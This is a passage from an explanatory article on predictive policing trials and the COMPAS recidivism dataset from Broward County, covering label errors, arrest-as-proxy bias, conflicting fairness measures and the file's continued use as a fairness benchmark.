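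Their strongest case is Chicago, where the police ranked people rather than places by their risk of involvement in a shooting. The list covered 398,684 people and relied heavily on arrests, which require no conviction. It gave a score to 56% of the city's Black men under 30. Federal investigators found that the police had treated this group unlawfully. More than a third of the people listed had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, yet almost 70% of those people had a high-risk score.

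In New Orleans, the data company Palantir analysed police records that the federal government had criticised as biased and incomplete. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned the data first. The city ended the contract in 2018.

For most of the nine jurisdictions, the study shows that bad records could have affected predictions, but secrecy prevented the researchers from tracing particular records to particular predictions. This risk is hard to remove because some false records look like any others. If an officer plants drugs on someone, for example, adjusting for patrols or reporting rates cannot identify the resulting arrest record as false.

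### Arrests in the Los Angeles experiment

Simulations don't show what real officers do with the maps. Between November 2011 and January 2013, researchers ran an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, they randomly chose whether officers got boxes selected by the PredPol method or by a human analyst, and the officers did not know which. PredPol used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

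Brantingham and colleagues later compared the arrests. Across the three divisions, officers made 5,470 arrests on analyst days and 5,325 on software days, after an adjustment for unequal numbers of days in one division. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between analyst days and software days.

Inside the boxes, arrests almost doubled, from 169 to 326, and arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182. The software's boxes also had about twice as many reported crimes. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, which suggests that officers were not quicker to arrest people in the software's boxes.

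This is good evidence that switching from analysts to software did not quickly change who was arrested in these divisions. It does not show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts' choices may have been just as biased. The study also could not detect a slow feedback loop, because the two methods alternated in the same places and later predictions could draw on crimes from both analyst days and software days. The researchers had no data on stops that ended without an arrest. The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's founders did this research.

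Evidence that the patrols prevent crime is mixed. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), the original study of the experiment, also covered a trial in Kent, England. In Los Angeles, an average amount of patrolling was associated with 7.4% less crime on days when the software directed patrols and 3.5% less on days when analysts did, but the difference between the two could have been due to chance. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review by the American think tank R Street, cautions that several of the study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol. It also reports that a randomised trial of another model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

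A trial in Pittsburgh was more encouraging. According to Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so the patrols added very few arrests to the records.

### Fewer than 100 hits in Plainfield

The Markup tested PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people. It compared 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018 with crimes later reported to the police. A prediction counted as correct if the right type of crime happened in the predicted box at any time during a shift of more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions (less than 0.5%) were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

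Patrols might have prevented some predicted crimes, so the journalists left out the 129 boxes that officers had visited. Including them made no significant difference. Some correct predictions could also have been counted as wrong because nobody reported the crimes, but even if victims reported only half of crimes, the success rate would still be below 1%.

The software had little chance of a high success rate because it issued about 80 predictions a day, while the city never had more than 22 reported crimes of any type in one day. The test also doesn't compare the predictions with boxes chosen at random or from an ordinary crime map. If a random box had a success rate of 0.1%, a rate of 0.4% would be four times as good. The predictions could be better than chance and still be useless to an officer, who would have to watch more than 200 boxes for a whole shift each to be present for one predicted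 crime.

Plainfield's police said they never used the predictions to direct patrols. The city had paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension.

### Where these systems stand in 2026

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had bought none of Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but it had acquired HunchLab, another crime-prediction tool, in 2018. Geolitica's closure therefore does not mean that American police have given up such tools.

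Some newer American systems flag people instead of places. A September 2026 article on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page describes Border Patrol units that reportedly analyse people's financial records and pass names to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

*Policing and AI*, a page from the research network SPRITE+ Hub, lists predicting crime hot spots among the uses of AI already under way in British policing. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the civil-liberties group Liberty objects that such tools have spread without oversight or testing. It wants compulsory independent tests, binding rules on the data police may use and a regulator to enforce them.

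*The predictors of police demand* (Home Office, July 2026) reviews evidence for England and Wales. Predicting demand is more realistic than predicting crime, because the police know how many calls they receive but not how many crimes are committed.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person or their personality traits. The ban concerns predictions about individuals, so it does not generally cover maps that predict where crime will happen.

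Cities can also respond to a crime map without sending more police. The Markup describes an analysis in Newark, New Jersey, which found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. Unreported assaults were still missing from the map, but building homes does not send officers to find more crime in the same places.

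## Predicting reoffending with the Broward County data

American courts use arrest records to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A well-known tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. Shortly after an arrest, staff go through more than 130 questions with the defendant. The software turns the answers and official records into scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. The company keeps the formula secret. American courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants, according to *Psychological AI*.

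Most researchers who study risk scores use data that came from journalists. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, had asked the US Sentencing Commission to find out whether the scores were biased. The commission did not start a study, so the investigative news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS itself in 2016. It wanted to audit one tool and did not plan to create a dataset for others to train and compare models on.

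### How ProPublica built the file

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the journalists chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial.

The scores came without any record of what people did next, so ProPublica downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Typing errors in names and dates caused some wrong matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the journalists found errors in 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 people in the final file have someone else's record or lack part of their own.

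ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years of their score. It left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The label therefore records a new arrest, which is a proxy for a new offence.

### Two measures of fairness that conflict

ProPublica treated medium and high scores alike as a prediction that someone would reoffend. The results differed by race:

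| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among those who scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe cited the last row, which shows that a medium or high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Equivant "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Other critics showed that the scores were equally calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were arrested again about equally often.

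Both sides can be right because the recorded reoffending rates differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 510 in the first group and 390 in the second have a new arrest. In both groups, a score flags 63% of the people with a new arrest, and 61% of everyone it flags has a new arrest. In the first group it flags 527 people, 206 of whom have no new arrest. These mistakes are 42% of the 490 people without a new arrest. In the second group it flags 403 people, and the 157 mistakes are 26% of the 610 people without a new arrest. The first group's percentage is higher because it has more mistakes and fewer people without a new arrest.

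Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without a new arrest whom the score flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest whom it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest, and p is the share of the whole group who do. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, any imperfect score, however accurate, must differ between the groups in FPR, FNR or both.

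A county could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants. A "high" rating would then mean a greater chance of arrest for a Black defendant than for a white one, so Northpointe's objection would apply. Chouldechova stresses that statistics cannot settle which measure is fair, because that depends on the consequences of a high rating. If the consequence is jail, the false positive rate matters a great deal, since it measures how often people who would not have reoffended lose their freedom.

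ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, which some critics thought was wrong. When it counted only high scores, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger relative gap than with medium scores included.

### The 998 people who should not be there

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake that three years of research on the dataset had missed. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could be followed for two years. Of these people, ProPublica removed only those with no new arrest.

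Suppose two people got their scores on 1 December 2014, which allows 16 months of follow-up. Police arrest one of them after ten months and never arrest the other. The first stays in the file as a reoffender, and the second disappears from it. As a result, all 998 people in the file with scores from after the cut-off date are reoffenders. Barenstein removed them:

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
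|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Had a new arrest, among those who scored medium or high | 61% | 52% |
| No new arrest, among those who scored low | 69% | 76% |

After the correction, Black defendants still have a much higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate than white defendants, which was ProPublica's main finding. The false positive rate does not change because it depends only on people without a new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changes because the 998 reoffenders removed had much the same scores as the others.

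The error has a larger effect on Northpointe's measure, the share of defendants with medium or high scores who had a new arrest. In the corrected file, that share is only 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. Northpointe used the faulty file in its reply without noticing the error. A model trained on that file would also overestimate the average risk by about nine percentage points. Barenstein thinks Northpointe probably didn't make the same mistake when it developed COMPAS, so the error affects research more than it affects defendants.

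### Arrest in place of offence

Correcting the dates still leaves the proxy label. Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups commit one offence within two years. In the first group an offence leads to an arrest 60% of the time, and in the second 30% of the time. The records then show reoffending rates of

0.30 × 60% = 18% and 0.30 × 30% = 9%

A model that fits these records perfectly gives the first group an average score twice as high as the second group's, although both groups offend equally often. Testing the model on held-back data from the same records would not reveal this. The model would also pass Northpointe's test, since 18% of the people with a score of 18% are arrested.

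Removing the group from the model's inputs may not help, because past arrests can carry the same information. If everyone had committed three earlier offences, people in the first group would have 1.8 past arrests on average and people in the second group 0.9. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quotes a former public defender in New Orleans who made this point from experience. She learned little from a Black man's three arrests, because police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things", but she thought a white man with three arrests had probably done something serious.

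The distortion is smaller for people who offend often. If arrests are independent, someone who commits five offences has a 99% chance of at least one arrest at the higher rate and an 83% chance at the lower one.

Using arrests as a proxy for reoffending also complicates the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. The 51% and 39% are arrest rates, and if uneven policing explains part of the difference, it also explains part of the conflict between the two measures. Some of the 805 Black and 349 white defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives may have reoffended without being caught, and some defendants who were arrested again may have done nothing wrong.

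### Whether violent crime is an exception

For drug offences, arrests depend heavily on where police patrol, as in Oakland. Many researchers have hoped that arrests for violent crime are more reliable, because officers have less freedom to ignore a violent offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on about 3.5 million violent offences that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every offence involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as either Black or white.

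| Share of offences that led to an arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The twofold difference in the worked example is therefore realistic for robbery, but in the opposite direction from what many people would expect. A model trained on these arrests would tend to underestimate the risk from Black offenders compared with white ones.

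Most of the racial gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates within each area, but Memphis accounted for half of the state's recorded assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by white offenders. A model trained on statewide arrests would probably underestimate the risk from people of either race in Memphis.

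Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. They could not tell which from their data. When they compared similar offences statistically, the remaining link between race and arrest was mostly small, and its direction changed with the sample.

The type of crime also matters. Only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest, so a model would give someone likely to commit rape a lower score than someone equally likely to commit an assault.

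These figures leave out the many violent crimes that victims never report. Some departments may also have failed to submit cases that ended without an arrest. Florida is not among the 16 states, so nobody can use the figures to correct the Broward file. The label in that file mixes violent crimes with drug and other offences, for which the bias may be in the opposite direction. The direction of the overall error is therefore unknown, and a developer who adjusted the data in the wrong direction would make the error worse.

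### Defendants who stay in jail

Arrest records don't show what a jailed defendant would have done if free. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a past decision determines who gets a label. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those released are arrested again. If all 1,000 had been released, the rearrest rate could have been anywhere from 14%, if none of the other 300 were arrested again, to 44%, if all of them were.

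Developers can train a model on the 700 and apply it to everyone, but *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions that must hold for this to work. Among defendants with the same recorded details, release must be unrelated to their actual risk, and every kind of defendant must have some chance of release. If either condition fails, the data may give only a range of possible values.

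The first condition often fails because judges know things that the records leave out, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out. For example, a judge may see two men with long criminal records, release the one who has a place to live and brings his employer to court, and jail the other. If this happens regularly, the model is trained only on the safer men with long records and underestimates the risk from the rest.

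Some labels look complete but are uninformative. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) found that defendants who had not fully paid their bail came to court 99.3% of the time. They were usually in jail, so they had no choice about appearing. A model trained on these labels could learn to associate unpaid bail with reliability.

The Broward data has a similar problem because ProPublica counted only time outside jail and prison, which excluded people who spent much of the two years in custody and had no new arrest.

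One way around the problem, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes it as a rule of thumb that researchers have applied to bail decisions. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, while a strict one releases 700 of 1,000, of whom 105 have a new arrest. The model ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk, and the researchers imagine jailing the riskiest 200 as well. That leaves 700 people whose outcomes are all known. If 84 of them had a new arrest, the lenient judge and the model together did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number.

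The comparison assumes that courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so that both judges see similar defendants. It cannot test a policy that releases more than 90%, because nobody knows what the 100 people jailed by the lenient judge would have done if released. The model's results also benefit from that judge's knowledge of those 100, whom the model might not have picked out by itself. In studies using this method, algorithms reduced reoffending more than some judges did, again measured by arrests.

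Another method fills in the missing labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes assuming that defendants would have reoffended if they are of a kind that judges consistently jail. This uses what judges know, but if they all share a mistaken belief about a group, the added labels will contain the same mistake.

### Risk scores and judges' decisions

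*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that judges and parole boards now routinely consult risk scores. An earlier experiment with the Broward data cast doubt on the usual argument for these tools, that they predict better than people do. Four hundred online participants read short descriptions of defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

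Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result when they repeated that experiment, but the algorithms beat the participants on three other datasets. A general conclusion about risk tools based on the Broward data alone would have been wrong.

Even an accurate score affects defendants only through how a court uses it. Bao and colleagues report that many judges ignore the recommendations, and that judges may depart from them more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Depending on the tool, a "high risk" label can mean a predicted chance of a new arrest anywhere from 10% to 42%. Under the guidelines for another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, courts should never use it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for the people with the highest scores.

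Researchers have recently begun to evaluate the score and the judge together. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new methods from Ben-Michael and colleagues that account for selective labels and replace rules of thumb with more rigorous estimates. Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated the methods in a real criminal justice setting.

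### From audit to benchmark

Researchers who invent a method for making models fairer usually test it on a standard dataset, or benchmark, so that others can compare results. The Broward file became one of the most popular benchmarks because it is free, concerns real people and records their race. Bao and colleagues argue that it is poorly suited to this purpose.

Research with the Broward County data has several problems besides the errors in the labels. A pretrial decision concerns the months before a trial, but the two-year follow-up includes arrests after the case has closed. The file treats Hispanic as a race, so a white or Black Hispanic person is counted in neither of the two groups that most studies compare. Some papers treat a high-risk score as the outcome a defendant would want because the file codes it as "positive".

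Publishing practices in computer science help keep the Broward County data in use. Conference reviewers may reject a paper that omits a familiar benchmark. They may also ask for a new experiment within less than a week, which isn't enough time to get access to court data and understand them. Bao and colleagues advise against using criminal justice data as a general test of fairness methods and suggest well-designed simulations instead. They want researchers who study the courts to work with criminologists and write datasheets for their data.

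*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts these criticisms but uses the file anyway, because its method improves on an earlier one tested on the same data. It presents the result only as a technical comparison. This is a reasonable use, much like comparing algorithms on the stroke table, as long as readers don't assume the best-performing method is the fairest for a court. A method that best equalises errors in predicting arrests may do worse at equalising errors in predicting offences.

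Researchers have continued to use the file. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 30 studies that used it. In September 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) still named it among the three datasets researchers use most often to test fairness methods. Many researchers get it ready-made from a software toolkit, as *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) did, and so never handle the original records. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) says that its benchmarks, including this one, "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning", although Barenstein had shown six years earlier that this file does.

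The 998 extra reoffenders also still affect results. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), from October, used ProPublica's sample of 6,172 people from the file, including 2,809 reoffenders. Barenstein's correction leaves only 2,253 reoffenders in the entire file, so at least 556 of the 2,809 should not be in the sample. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), from the same month, also applied ProPublica's filters, and 47.1% of the people in its test data count as reoffenders.

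Other studies use the file to draw conclusions about the justice system. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes that making COMPAS fairer need not reduce the accuracy that matters. It examines bias in the dataset separately from bias in the model, which many studies fail to do. But researchers using this file can measure accuracy only against recorded arrests in one county in the mid-2010s, so the finding needs testing elsewhere before a court relies on it.

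Researchers can also change the data to suit a narrower question. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied how people make parole decisions with help from AI. To keep racial bias in the data from influencing participants, the researchers generated artificial profiles from the data, with each group reoffending at the same rate. This made the profiles unrepresentative of Broward County, which did not matter for the experiment.

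To test fairness methods in general, researchers can now use FairGround, a larger collection of datasets released in 2025. A method that works on many of these datasets is less likely to have succeeded because of one dataset's quirks, but someone still has to check where each dataset's labels came from.
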